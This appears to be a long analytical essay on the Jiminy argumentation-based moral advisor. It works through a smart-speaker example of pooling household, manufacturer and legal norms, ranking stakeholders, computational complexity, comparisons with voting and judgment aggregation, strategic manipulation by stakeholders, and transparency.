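The advisor applies a stricter test to facts and permissions, which it passes on only if they belong to every extension, according to Liao and colleagues' extended abstract. Using different tests for facts and obligations can lead to a bad recommendation. Suppose one stakeholder's norms classify a remark as blasphemy and require the speaker to alert the police to blasphemy. Another stakeholder's norms classify the remark as a joke, which rules out blasphemy, and require nothing. Combining their arguments produces one extension with the blasphemy and the call to the police, and another with the joke. Only the first contains an obligation,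 so no obligations conflict, and the advisor recommends calling the police even though it does not accept that there has been any blasphemy.

Liao and colleagues treat a case much like this one as a dilemma when they introduce the term informally, but their formal definition requires a second obligation. The other stakeholder could prevent the call with a norm against alerting the police to jokes. A stakeholder who sees no reason to act has no influence on the result under this definition.

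### Which arguments are stronger

Some kinds of argument outrank others, whoever supplies them:

- A brute fact outranks an institutional fact and an obligation.
- An institutional fact outranks an obligation.
- A permission outranks an obligation.

Two arguments of the same kind rank equally, except that permissions are not comparable with each other. Permissions are not comparable with facts either, since being allowed to do something doesn't conflict with how things are.

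Ranking facts above obligations is another guard against wishful thinking. Liao and colleagues imagine one norm that classifies a component of the smart speaker as planned obsolescence, and another under which a company selling such devices ought not to be doing business legally in Norway. The manufacturer is doing business there legally, and this institutional fact defeats the obligation, which the advisor then leaves out of its recommendation, as it does with other violated obligations.

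An argument A attacks an argument B if A's conclusion is a contrary of B's conclusion, or of the conclusion of any step that leads to it. There are two ways for A to defeat B:

- *Direct defeat*: A attacks a step in B, and A is at least as strong as that step.
- *Reverse defeat*: a step in B attacks A's conclusion, but that step is weaker than A.

Reverse defeat is necessary because the contrary relation can be asymmetric. Suppose "keep the recording" is listed as a contrary of "the recording no longer exists", but not the converse. An obligation to keep the recording would then attack the fact that it no longer exists. This attack fails because the fact is stronger, but the fact does not attack the obligation in return. Without reverse defeat, the obligation and the fact could belong to the same extension, and the advisor could recommend keeping a recording that does not exist.

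With these definitions, Liao and colleagues prove several results that hold for complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions. Apart from permissions, the conclusions in an extension never contradict each other. Each permission is compatible with every obligation in the same extension, though an extension may contain opposite permissions, such as permission to record and permission not to. An extension that contains an argument also contains every step of it. For example, the advisor cannot accept that a company must follow the GDPR because it does business in Norway while rejecting the claim that it does business there.

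The paper also compares the extensions with the largest consistent sets of norms, its other way of handling conflicts. Everything an extension concludes also follows from one of these sets. Stable extensions match these sets exactly, while the other kinds may conclude less.

These guarantees help a machine that acts on a single extension, but they do not make dilemmas less likely, because a dilemma is a conflict between the conclusions of different extensions.

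### The smart speaker, level by level

The smart speaker's six norms and four brute facts yield five arguments at first, and a sixth when the advisor pools the norms:

| Argument | Reason | Conclusion | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The manufacturer made the speaker | Comply with the law | law |
| A2 | The speaker collects user data | Protect privacy | household |
| A3 | The data indicate a threat | Report the threat | household |
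| A4 | The manufacturer is registered in Norway | It does business legally in Norway | manufacturer |
| A5 | The data indicate a threat | Collect data without permission | manufacturer |
| A6 | A4 | Comply with the GDPR | manufacturer and law |

All of these except A4 conclude with an obligation. They have equal rank, so every attack between them is also a defeat. These are the preferred extensions at each level, leaving out the brute facts, which belong to all of them:

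| Level | Extension | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (law) | A1 | comply with the law |
| Individual (household) | A2 | protect privacy |
| Individual (manufacturer) | A4, A5 | collect data without permission |
| Combined | A3, A4, A5 | collect data without permission, report the threat |
| Combined | A2, A4 | protect privacy |
| Integrated | A1, A3, A4, A6 | comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR |
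| Integrated | A3, A4, A5 | collect data without permission, report the threat |
| Integrated | A2, A4, A6 | protect privacy, comply with the GDPR |

At the individual level, each stakeholder's obligation conflicts with those of the other two, so there are three dilemmas. The household's own norms have already put privacy ahead of reporting the threat to many lives, so if the speaker held a vote at this point, no stakeholder would vote to report it.

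At the combined level, these defeats hold:

- A1 and A2 defeat each other.
- A2 and A5 defeat each other.
- A5 defeats A1.
- A2 defeats A3.

The manufacturer's argument for collecting data, A5, defeats the privacy argument and so reinstates the household's argument for reporting. If the speaker instead accepts the privacy argument, that argument defeats all the others except A4.

The article's summary list of these defeats omits the defeat of A5 by A2. This must be a mistake, because the two arguments defeat each other in the explanation just before the list, and the extension {A2, A4} depends on that defeat. Without it, nothing would defeat A5, the only extension would be {A3, A4, A5}, and the advisor would tell the speaker to collect data without permission.

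Liao and colleagues count two of the three original dilemmas as solved at this level, those between the law and each of the other stakeholders. But these dilemmas are solved only because the law's argument, A1, has dropped out. A5 attacks A1, and A1 cannot defend itself because it does not attack A5. The only argument that defeats A5 is the privacy argument, which also conflicts with A1. The speaker must now choose between the household's privacy and the manufacturer's data collection, and neither option includes an obligation to comply with the law.

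If complying with the law were also a contrary of collecting data without permission, as seems natural, A1 would defeat A5 in return. This would add a third extension, {A1, A3, A4}, and both "solved" dilemmas would remain. The progress at the combined level therefore comes from a single one-way entry in the shared table of contraries. There is also a new dilemma between protecting privacy and reporting the threat, since each now belongs to an extension.

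At the integrated level, the manufacturer's classification now triggers the law's GDPR norm, which produces A6. A6 and A5 defeat each other, which gives A1 a defender, so complying with the law is an option again.

Pooling the norms increases the number of dilemmas from two to five. The two involving the law are back, the two from the combined level remain, and the fifth is between complying with the GDPR and collecting data without permission. Liao and colleagues say that pooling "actually worsens the situation" in this example.

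The combined level does better if the aim is to reduce the number of dilemmas, but it dropped the law's argument only because the law's norms lacked that classification. The three extensions at the integrated level are harder to act on but describe the disagreement more accurately. They also show some agreement, since two of the three include reporting the threat.

### When pooling settles a dispute

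Liao and colleagues then change one legal norm so that it permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy, instead of requiring them to comply with the GDPR. The individual and combined levels do not change, because the law still lacks the classification that triggers the norm. At the integrated level, the manufacturer's norm supplies that classification, and the resulting permission defeats the privacy argument. Liao and colleagues find a single extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

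Their result assumes that the permission also defeats A5, the argument for collecting data without permission. But they list permission not to protect privacy as a contrary of protecting privacy, not of collecting data. The listed contraries still give only one extension, but it contains A5 instead of A1, and the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. Pooling the norms settles the dispute either way, but whether the speaker complies with the law depends on whether the table also lists that permission as a contrary of collecting data.

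What settles the dispute here is the fixed rule that permissions outrank obligations. The pooled norms contribute by making the permission apply.

Liao and colleagues leave to future work the conditions under which each level resolves every dilemma. Pooling will fail, however, if all contraries are symmetric, nobody disputes the facts or classifications, no fact rules out an obligation, and nobody grants a permission. Every argument for an obligation then defeats whatever defeats it, so it can defend itself and belongs to at least one preferred extension. Any two conflicting obligations therefore form a dilemma, however many arguments or norms the advisor pools.

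Pooling can settle such a conflict only if there is some asymmetry between the sides, such as an exception that one stakeholder has granted or a fact that refutes a classification another stakeholder relies on. Such asymmetries are probably common in law, where rules have many exceptions. They are less likely when two people understand the situation the same way but want different things. For example, if the parents want the house to call them, the lawmaker wants it to call the police, and both know all the facts, pooling their norms does not help.

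This limits the claim that the system handles disagreement better because it looks at the content of the norms before ranking the stakeholders. The two speaker examples show that this approach can work and can fail, but not how often it works. In both, the result depends on details of the contraries that a designer could easily have filled in differently.

### The choice of extension

So far the advisor has used preferred extensions. Another choice can change the advice even if the norms and facts stay the same.

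At both the combined and integrated levels, the grounded extension contains only the brute facts and A4. These establish that the speaker's manufacturer does business legally in Norway, but not what the speaker should do.

This passes the test for dilemmas. A graph has exactly one grounded extension, and its obligations never conflict, so the combined level can never contain a dilemma. An advisor that used grounded extensions and stopped at the first level without a dilemma would never pool the norms or rank the stakeholders. It would treat every dispute as resolved, often without making a recommendation. A better test would also require the recommendation to address the options.

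Liao and colleagues again choose preferred extensions and warn that grounded ones easily lead to empty recommendations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives similar advice for any graph in which arguments attack each other, attack themselves or form cycles.

When the fixed priorities settle a dispute, cautious reasoning loses no conclusions. For example, when the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, the grounded extension is the same as the only preferred extension. It would make sense for the advisor to compute the grounded extension first and look further only if it leaves the question open.

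The speaker's two preferred extensions at the combined level are also stable, so each defeats every argument it leaves out. But a graph with a cycle of defeats may have no stable extension. Suppose the law's obligation defeats the household's, the household's defeats the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer's defeats the law's, with none of these defeats mutual. Then there is no stable extension, and the only preferred extension contains none of the three obligations. The test would again find no dilemma, although all three stakeholders disagree.

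Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such cycles cause trouble and suggest that rules about who takes priority could break them. This can work only if the advisor continues past the combined level even when it finds no dilemma there. If no useful extension exists, they say, the advisor can let the machine choose among all its options.

*Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) reports on a contest between programs that solve argument graphs. It includes an example with eight arguments for which these rules all give different results. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The graph has no stable extension and two preferred extensions, {a, h} and {b, d, h}.

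The contest also included the *ideal* extension, the largest admissible set whose members belong to every preferred extension. In this example it is {h}. A cautious advisor could use the ideal extension to act on what every side of a dispute accepts, which can be more than the grounded extension allows. It would not help the speaker, because the speaker's preferred extensions share no obligation at either the combined or the integrated level.

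### The cost of an answer

The choice also affects how long the advisor may need. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, survey what is known about the worst cases:

| Extension | How many exist | Is an argument in at least one? | Is it in all of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | exactly one | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Preferred | one or more | NP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
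| Stable | none or more | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Ideal | exactly one | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | Θ₂ᴾ-complete |

*Polynomial time* means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the graph, which usually makes a problem manageable. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but computer scientists think it highly unlikely that any method can always find one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, the counterpart, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, and the class Θ₂ᴾ lies between NP and Π₂ᴾ.

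The difference between the last two columns matters for preferred extensions. An argument belongs to at least one preferred extension if some admissible set contains it, because every admissible set is part of a preferred extension. Proving that an argument belongs to all of them requires showing that there is no preferred extension without it, and even checking that a given set is preferred is hard.

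To test for dilemmas, the advisor can check whether each obligation belongs to at least one preferred extension, then whether any two of the accepted obligations are contraries. If none are, it recommends the accepted obligations. It needs to list the extensions only if it is going to describe the alternatives. Facts and permissions require a harder check, because the advisor passes them on only if every preferred extension contains them.

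This greatly reduces the work, because there can be very many extensions. Gaspers and Li (2019) note in *Enumeration of Preferred Extensions in Almost Oriented Digraphs* that a graph of n arguments can have up to about 3^(n/3) preferred extensions. It reaches this maximum when the arguments form separate groups of three and those in each group all attack each other. In a moral council, this would happen if three stakeholders each wanted something different on several unrelated questions. Ten such questions would give 30 arguments and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 preferred extensions, one for each combination of winners, but the advisor could still find the dilemmas with 30 queries.

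Mutual attacks cause much of this growth. Gaspers and Li show that if no two arguments attack each other, the number of preferred extensions grows no faster than about 1.2321ⁿ, compared with 1.4423ⁿ in general. They also prove that, even without mutual attacks, no algorithm can list all the preferred extensions in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the list unless P = NP. So the list can take a long time to produce even when it is short.

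Acyclic graphs, in which no chain of attacks leads back to its start, are computationally much easier. Dvořák and Dunne point out that the grounded extension of such a graph is also its only preferred and only stable extension. A graph with only one extension contains no dilemma, so the combined and integrated graphs that are certain to be easy are those with no dilemma to resolve.

These results all take the graph as given, but pooling norms can make the graph much larger. Suppose two stakeholders each supply a chain of ten constitutive norms, in which each concept leads to the next, and both use the same concepts. At the combined level, there are two arguments for the last concept, one from each stakeholder. At the integrated level, an argument can use either stakeholder's norm at each step, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arguments for the same conclusion. A well-designed program would treat these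 arguments as equivalent, but the definitions count them as different.

In their extended abstract, Liao and colleagues describe their approach as tractable. That is plausible for a speaker with six arguments, but computing preferred extensions is not tractable in general, though the worst cases may be rare. Programs usually translate these problems for a general-purpose solver, and the abstract suggests one such tool, answer set programming. But Liao and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear how many stakeholders and norms the advisor could handle in a device that has to react within a second.

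### Stopping early

In the full article, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that each level adds arguments or defeats, and that the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For self-driving cars and other machines that must decide quickly, they propose an *anytime algorithm*, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer it has. The advisor would start at the individual level and move up through the levels until a deadline.

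The machine can also narrow the set of options it wants advice on, for instance by starting from those that the most urgent norms require. But if an option is in the set, its contraries and any options it is a contrary of must be included too. In the speaker's case, the options are so closely connected that narrowing leaves none of them out. If the machine starts with reporting the threat, it has to add protecting privacy, then complying with the law and collecting data without permission, and finally complying with the GDPR.

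In sensitive applications, the stakeholders might agree to stop at the first level at which there is no dilemma and accept its recommendation, even if there is time to continue. This would avoid ranking stakeholders unnecessarily, and might also prevent the advisor from combining one stakeholder's norms with a rival's judgements. For example, a manufacturer may well object if its registration in Norway is used as a premise in the argument against it.

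Liao and colleagues expect that recommendations generally improve at higher levels. If so, stopping early generally gives a worse recommendation, and a stakeholder can exploit this. Suppose the manufacturer adds a norm that permits the speaker not to protect privacy when it finds a threat. At the combined level, this permission defeats the privacy argument, and no other argument there defeats the argument for collecting data. Only one extension remains, in which the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. Since there is no dilemma, an advisor that stops at the first opportunity would stop here and side with the manufacturer.

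At the integrated level, the GDPR argument would appear and defeat the argument for collecting data. The framework would again have two extensions, one as before and one in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. With more time, the advisor would go from a definite answer to a tie. If the algorithm is interrupted, its answer may therefore favour a stakeholder whose opponents have a good reply that the advisor has not yet constructed, so it is not always a rougher version of the final answer.

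## Who decides when the arguments leave a tie?

When the pooled norms still contain a dilemma, as they do for the speaker that has detected a threat, the Jiminy advisor ranks the stakeholders. This fourth level uses norms that belong to the advisor itself. Each one puts one stakeholder above another under a stated condition, and Liao and colleagues give the speaker three:

- If the speaker collects user data, the law ranks above the manufacturer.
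- If there is a threat, the law ranks above the household.
- If there is no threat, the household ranks above the law.

The advisor has to argue for a ranking, as for any other conclusion. Opposite rankings are contraries, so arguments for them attack each other. The advisor can also combine two rankings. If the household ranks above the law and the law ranks above the manufacturer, then the household ranks above the manufacturer.

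### How a ranking changes the defeats

A ranking makes the higher stakeholder's arguments stronger than the lower one's, provided that they are of the same kind. An attack from the weaker argument then fails. If the stronger argument had no attack of its own, it now defeats its attacker anyway, by reverse defeat. With a threat, the speaker's two active rankings have these effects:

| Conflict | Before the ranking | After the ranking |
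|---|---|---|
| Comply with the law, protect privacy | each defeats the other | the law's argument defeats privacy |
| Comply with the law, collect data | collecting data defeats the law's argument | the law's argument defeats collecting data |
| Comply with the GDPR, collect data | each defeats the other | the GDPR argument defeats collecting data |
| Protect privacy, collect data | each defeats the other | no change |
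| Protect privacy, report the threat | privacy defeats reporting | no change |

Nothing now defeats the law's argument or the GDPR argument. The law's argument defeats the privacy argument, and this reinstates the household's argument for reporting. One extension remains, so the speaker should comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR.

A set of accepted arguments contains the rankings that help determine which sets are acceptable. To handle this circularity, the advisor takes a candidate set, revises the defeats according to its rankings, and checks that the set is still an extension of the revised graph. The candidates that favour privacy or data collection fail this test because they contain the same two rankings, under which the law's argument defeats them.

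Liao and colleagues adapted the test from Gerhard Brewka's 1994 method, which also required the set to be an extension before the revision. They dropped that requirement because of a variant of the speaker without the GDPR norm. Before the ranking, that variant has two preferred extensions, one for privacy and one for collecting data and reporting, and neither includes complying with the law. After the ranking, the only extension is for complying with the law and reporting the threat, so Brewka's method would accept no set.

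So the fourth level can do more than break ties. In this variant, the stakeholders' arguments had excluded the law's position, and the fourth level restores it only because of who put it forward.

### The speaker without a threat

The article states the third ranking norm but never applies it. Suppose the other facts stay the same and the context includes the fact that there is no threat. The arguments for reporting and for collecting data disappear, since both depended on the threat. Complying with the law and protecting privacy still defeat each other, which leaves a dilemma at each of the first three levels. The household now outranks the law, so privacy wins:

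| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked of the law and the household | law | household |
| Advice | comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR | protect privacy, comply with the GDPR |

The speaker should still comply with the GDPR, but complying with the law is no longer among the conclusions. This odd result arises because the shared table of contraries lists privacy as conflicting with obeying the law in general but not with obeying the GDPR.

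The third norm also requires the smart speaker to establish that there is no threat. If it has only failed to find one, neither ranking of the law and the household applies, and their dilemma remains. A device that listens to ordinary conversation can rarely prove that nobody is planning anything, so it would have to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety or go without an answer most of the time.

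### Can a stakeholder promote itself?

Suppose the law ranks above the household whenever a remark counts as a threat. The law classifies a remark as a threat, and the household classifies it as a joke. Being a joke is a contrary of being a threat, but not vice versa, so the household's argument should win. Yet a set containing the law's classification would pass the test above, because that classification gives the law priority, and the priority makes the classification strong enough to defeat the household's.

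To prevent this, Liao and colleagues require the classifications and rankings in a set to form an extension by themselves before any ranking takes effect. At that stage the household's argument defeats the law's, so the law never gains priority.

The condition only prevents an opinion from surviving because of a ranking it triggered. They say it stops a stakeholder from using its own opinion to activate a ranking in its own favour, but a stakeholder can still do this. If being a joke and being a threat exclude each other, both classifications survive the first stage, and the law has priority in one of the two resulting sets. If the household never classified the remark, nothing opposes the law's opinion, and the law gains priority from it outright.

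### Priority without a ranking norm

An argument can use norms from several stakeholders, so the advisor needs a rule for comparing groups. Under Definition 26 of the article, argument A gains priority over argument B, of the same kind, if it meets two conditions:

- A uses a norm from at least one stakeholder that B does not use.
- Every stakeholder that only A uses ranks above every stakeholder that only B uses.

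If A uses all of B's stakeholders and one more, the second condition holds automatically, because B has no other stakeholders to outrank. This is true of the GDPR argument, which uses the law's norm and the manufacturer's classification, while the argument for collecting data uses only the manufacturer's norm. Liao and colleagues list this priority among the effects of the ranking norms, but it would exist without any ranking norms. At the fourth level, an advisor without them would still reject collecting data, leaving only the household's privacy argument in conflict with the arguments for obeying the law and reporting the threat.

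A ranking norm cannot reverse this priority either. If the advisor ranked the manufacturer above both the law and the household, the GDPR argument would still have priority. The argument for collecting data could never gain priority, because every stakeholder it uses also appears in the GDPR argument. An argument built partly from the manufacturer's own norm would therefore override the manufacturer's only obligation, even though the manufacturer ranked highest.

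The manufacturer supplied a classification that the GDPR argument depends on, but it doesn't back the argument itself. This makes the rule hard to defend on the grounds that an argument with more backers has wider support. A household that understood the rule could write "if the manufacturer does business legally in Norway, protect privacy", and the resulting argument would outrank the one for collecting data.

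A better rule might compare only the stakeholders who supplied each argument's final norm. The advice in the threat case would stay the same, and a norm that ranked the manufacturer first would have its intended effect.

### Where do the ranking norms get their authority?

Liao and colleagues take the ranking norms as given and say only that their source depends on the domain. In one place they say the norms establish which stakeholders are more authoritative, and in another that the norms select the stakeholder with the most relevant expertise. Authority and expertise are different justifications for deferring to a stakeholder. Expertise is a good reason to defer to someone about whether a remark is a threat, but a weaker one when the law calls for contacting the police, the parents object, and no facts are in dispute.

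The article models its ranking norms on private international law, which determines whose law applies when, for example, an inheritance involves several countries. No country ranks above the others, and Liao and colleagues note that each has its own rules for such cases, while the advisor has a single set. But a country's own legislature and courts make its rules, and nobody has comparable standing to write the advisor's rules for the household, the manufacturer and the state together.

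If the lawmaker writes the ranking norms, it decides when the law outranks the household's norms. If the manufacturer writes them, a party to the dispute again decides how it is settled. The stakeholders could write them jointly, but they would need a way to settle disagreements about the rankings. Liao and colleagues intend the ranking norms as a second layer that counters any bias in the stakeholders' own norms, but no further layer counters bias in the rankings.

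They reject a fixed order of stakeholders, and the speaker's order changes with the context. But the speaker always collects data, so the law always outranks the manufacturer. The other two norms cover every case in which the speaker knows whether there is a threat, so a designer could replace all three with a two-row table.

The fixed ethical choice is therefore now about whose norms prevail rather than which moral theory is right. This is an improvement in some ways, because the advisor makes the choice only when the other levels have failed, and a user can read three short norms more easily than a program's implicit priorities. But when the stakeholders want incompatible things, pooling does not help and the outcome depends entirely on the ranking norm.

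Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines considerations such as values and uncertainties, from social aggregation, which deals with differences between people. In these terms, the fourth level turns a moral question about privacy and safety into a social one about the household and the law. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have to make such choices at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out".

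The ranking norms may also fail to produce an answer, for instance if two of them conflict. Liao and colleagues then suggest either leaving the machine free to choose or giving it the obligations from a largest possible group of extensions that contains no dilemma. They call the second option more biased but more constructive, and leave open how to choose the group.

### The case for and against voting

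Both Jiminy papers reject majority rule. In 2019, Liao and colleagues argued that a "yes" or "no" from each stakeholder is not enough when stakeholders may reason from different ethical theories. But they accepted that the machine should take an action if every stakeholder considers it ethical. In 2023, they conceded that argumentation, like voting, can end in a tie, but said its explanations make up for this.

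The best reply from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, is that people can vote in other ways than for or against an action. *Policy Aggregation* considers people who want different behaviour from the same AI system, and shows that approval voting, the Borda count and several other methods can be applied in practice. In approval voting, each voter accepts as many options as they like, while in a Borda count, voters rank the options and each place earns points.

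Stakeholders could use either method to choose among the speaker's three integrated extensions. If each stakeholder approves every extension that contains an obligation from one of its own norms, each extension gets two approvals, so approval voting does not break the tie.

A Borda count does. Let first place earn two points, second place one and last place none, with tied options sharing their points. The law prefers the extension with two of its obligations to the one with one. The manufacturer puts collecting data first and is indifferent between the others. For the household, assume that privacy comes first, as it does when the advisor evaluates the household's norms alone:

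| Stakeholder | Law, report, GDPR | Collect data, report | Privacy, GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Manufacturer | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Household | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Privacy wins, and the speaker does not report a threat to many lives. If the household puts reporting first instead, the totals are 4, 3.5 and 1.5, and the vote gives the same advice as the ranking norms. The result depends on how the household ranks its own two norms, and the Jiminy advisor does not consider that ranking. I think this counts in favour of voting, though avatars would need to hold such preferences in advance.

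### Voting on the arguments

Stakeholders can also vote on reasons instead of actions. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) study voters who share one argument graph and label each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. Each voter must accept an argument exactly when they reject everything that defeats it, and reject it exactly when they accept something that defeats it. The group then gives each argument its most popular label.

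This rule treats all voters and arguments alike, and it never accepts two arguments when one defeats the other. But the group's labels may not fit together even if every voter's do. Suppose two arguments defeat the case for reporting a recording: that the people in it were joking, and that the authorities already know. Their direct opposites are that the people were serious and that the authorities do not know.

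| Argument | Household | Manufacturer | Law | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were joking | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| The authorities already know | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Report the recording | reject | reject | accept | reject |

The majority opposes the report and also rejects both reasons for opposing it. A machine that followed this vote could not use the group's own judgements to justify its decision. If these were the stakeholders' norms, the Jiminy advisor would instead recommend the report, because a single extension supports it and nobody has supplied a contrary obligation.

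Changing how the votes are counted doesn't solve the problem. Each argument in the table has one vote to accept and two to reject, and a different voter accepts each one. A rule that treats voters alike and arguments alike must therefore give all three arguments the same label. It can't accept them all, since two of them defeat the third, and it can't reject them all, since the report would then be rejected without any accepted argument against it. That leaves "undecided", which no voter chose. Awad and colleagues prove this impossibility for any number of voters divisible by three, which includes the speaker's three stakeholders.

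A similar result holds for an even number of voters. Suppose "tell only the parents" and "tell only the police" defeat each other, and both defeat "delete the recording". Half the voters accept the first, half accept the second, and everyone rejects deletion. Equal treatment requires the group to give the first two proposals the same label, and it can't accept both because they defeat each other, so it accepts neither. But then it can't reject deletion, even though every voter does, because it would have to accept one of the other two proposals to do so.

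One option is to leave more arguments undecided. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) describes three methods whose outcome never goes against any individual's judgement. In the deletion example, such an outcome would have to leave all three arguments undecided. Awad and colleagues instead look for graphs on which the plurality rule is safe. The rule is safe for an argument if the status of everything that defeats the argument is tied to the argument's own status, so that the voters are in effect deciding a single question. The report fails this condition because it depends on two separate questions, whether the people were joking and whether the authorities know.

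### Combining different graphs

Voters may also disagree about which arguments attack which. *Collective argumentation* (2017), by Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday, surveys aggregation problems for argumentation frameworks, including merging several graphs and combining judgements about one. In the Jiminy advisor, the shared table of contraries fixes the attacks. A single one-way entry in that table determined the speaker's options at the combined level, so it would be reasonable to let stakeholders submit their own contraries.

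*Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) examines rules for merging such graphs. Under majority rule, the merged graph includes an attack if most stakeholders' graphs do, and this can create a cycle that none of them contains. Suppose one stakeholder thinks that A attacks B and B attacks C, a second that B attacks C and C attacks A, and a third that C attacks A and A attacks B. Each graph has a clear answer, with two accepted arguments. Each of the three attacks has two supporters, so the merged graph includes them all and forms a cycle. Its grounded and preferred extensions are empty.

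Chen and Endriss then ask which rules preserve a feature that all the submitted graphs share:

| Shared feature | Rules that preserve it |
|---|---|
| A given set of arguments has no internal conflict | every rule that includes only attacks someone supports |
| A given set of arguments is admissible | the nomination rule, if all stakeholders count equally |
| The grounded extension is not empty | only rules that give someone a veto |
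| The graph has no cycles | only rules that give someone a veto |
| A given argument is acceptable | only dictatorships |

The *nomination rule* includes every attack that at least one stakeholder supports. A stakeholder with a veto can keep any attack out of the merged graph, and a dictatorship copies one stakeholder's graph. The results below the first row assume that the merging rule treats all attacks alike and decides on each one based only on who supports it. The results on admissible sets and acceptable arguments hold for graphs with at least four arguments, and those on vetoes require at least as many arguments as stakeholders.

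The last row is the most troubling for a moral council. Even if everyone agrees that an argument is acceptable, each for their own reasons, a fair rule of this kind can produce a graph in which it is not. Rules applied to the whole graph can avoid the problem, for example by choosing an acceptable graph as close as possible to the submitted ones, but Chen and Endriss warn that such rules are computationally intractable. *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* concludes that no existing method is fully satisfactory and that some of the proposed requirements are too demanding.

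These theorems assume that everyone submits attacks over the same arguments. The Jiminy advisor's stakeholders supply different arguments, so the theorems do not show that it fails. They would become relevant if stakeholders could vote on the table of contraries. The nomination rule has the most appeal there because it accepts every objection, but accepting more objections also produces more ties. For example, if only the law listed compliance as a contrary of collecting data, that entry would restore two dilemmas at the combined level.

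Merging graphs does not avoid the problems of merging value rankings either. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* presents both methods as equally justifiable ways for people with different rankings to reach a collective view. In the smart home, majority voting on the rankings of autonomy, privacy and legality produced a cycle. If three arguments attack one another and each promotes a different one of these values, then with the same rankings, majority voting on the successful attacks produces the same cycle among the arguments.

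### Who counts, and who gains from strategy?

All of these methods need a list of stakeholders. The speaker records guests as well as the household, and in the smart home the teenager has the most to lose, but the parents want something else. Liao and colleagues mention people who share an environment with a machine, and the difference between owning and leasing a device, but their formalism takes the list as an input. Seth Baum points out that approaches without social choice also have to decide whether to count future generations or the AI itself.

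Argumentation does have an advantage over voting here. With voting, the manufacturer gains a vote if it registers a subsidiary as a separate stakeholder, but repeating an argument in a graph doesn't make it stronger. This protection ends at the fourth level, because the speaker's norms rank the law above the manufacturer but not above the subsidiary. If the subsidiary supplies the norm for collecting data, the law's argument no longer outranks it, and collecting data is again one of two possible answers to the threat.

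The order in which stakeholders submit their norms also matters. Liao and colleagues observed in 2019 that a user who writes norms after seeing those of the manufacturer and the law may have an unfair advantage, and suggested studying this with social choice theory. This advantage is easy to use in the 2023 advisor. A household that has read the manufacturer's norms can add "if there is a threat, the speaker may refrain from collecting data without permission". Permissions outrank obligations, and nothing at the first three levels can defeat a permission that rests directly on brute facts, so the manufacturer could not restore its obligation even if it could add more norms afterwards.

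It could retaliate, though, by permitting the speaker not to protect privacy. If every stakeholder cancelled its rivals' obligations this way, no contested obligation would remain, and the advisor would find no dilemma and give no guidance on the disputed options. If stakeholders all submitted at the same time, none would have the advantage of going last, but those who expected rivals to use permissions could still write their own in advance.

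A stakeholder can also benefit from withholding a norm. If there is a threat and the manufacturer leaves out its classification as a business in Norway, the ranking norms still defeat the argument for collecting data, but the advice no longer includes complying with the GDPR. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* warns that stakeholders may not want to disclose their arguments to a system that requires all knowledge to be explicit, and that the stored models of stakeholders may expose sensitive information. Strategic withholding is therefore harder to detect, because a stakeholder may also have an honest reason to withhold something.

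Voting rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, under every deterministic voting rule except a dictatorship a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Much less is known about argument graphs. Awad and colleagues say that nobody has established how their conditions relate to strategic voting, and Chen and Endriss leave for future work the incentives of people who want a particular argument accepted.

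Even honest reports may not prevent manipulation. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) describes how someone could bias an AI system that follows a society's combined values by manipulating those values. Similarly, a manufacturer with a large advertising budget could try to persuade the households that buy its speaker that constant recording keeps their families safe. If it succeeds, they may leave out the privacy norm of their own accord, and the advisor will represent their new views accurately.

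## Does an argument graph make a moral decision transparent?

When the speaker has detected a threat, the Jiminy advisor recommends reporting it, even though this compromises the household's privacy. The household may well ask why, and Liao and colleagues chose argumentation partly because it can produce an answer. But people who call a decision transparent may mean that the norms are *open*, so that anyone can read them, that the decision is *traceable*, so that someone can find out whose norms led to it, or that the people it affects *understand* it.

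### Reading the norms

The speaker's six norms and three ranking norms fit on a page, and a regulator can read them without knowing any logic. Predicting what the speaker will do is harder. Someone who reads that the household wants threats reported would not guess that the household's arguments, taken alone, lead to a decision against reporting. That result depends on the shared table of contraries, so a manufacturer that wanted to be open would have to publish the table too, preferably with some worked cases.

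Openness can also compromise privacy. The architecture in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, like the Jiminy advisor, needs norms in a structured and explicit form, which can reveal private information about whoever supplied them. Exceptions seem especially revealing because people usually have a personal reason for writing them. If a family's norms permit the house not to alert the police about medical smoking, a reader may infer that someone in the family is ill. A norm that forbids the house to tell a named visitor who is at home reveals even more.

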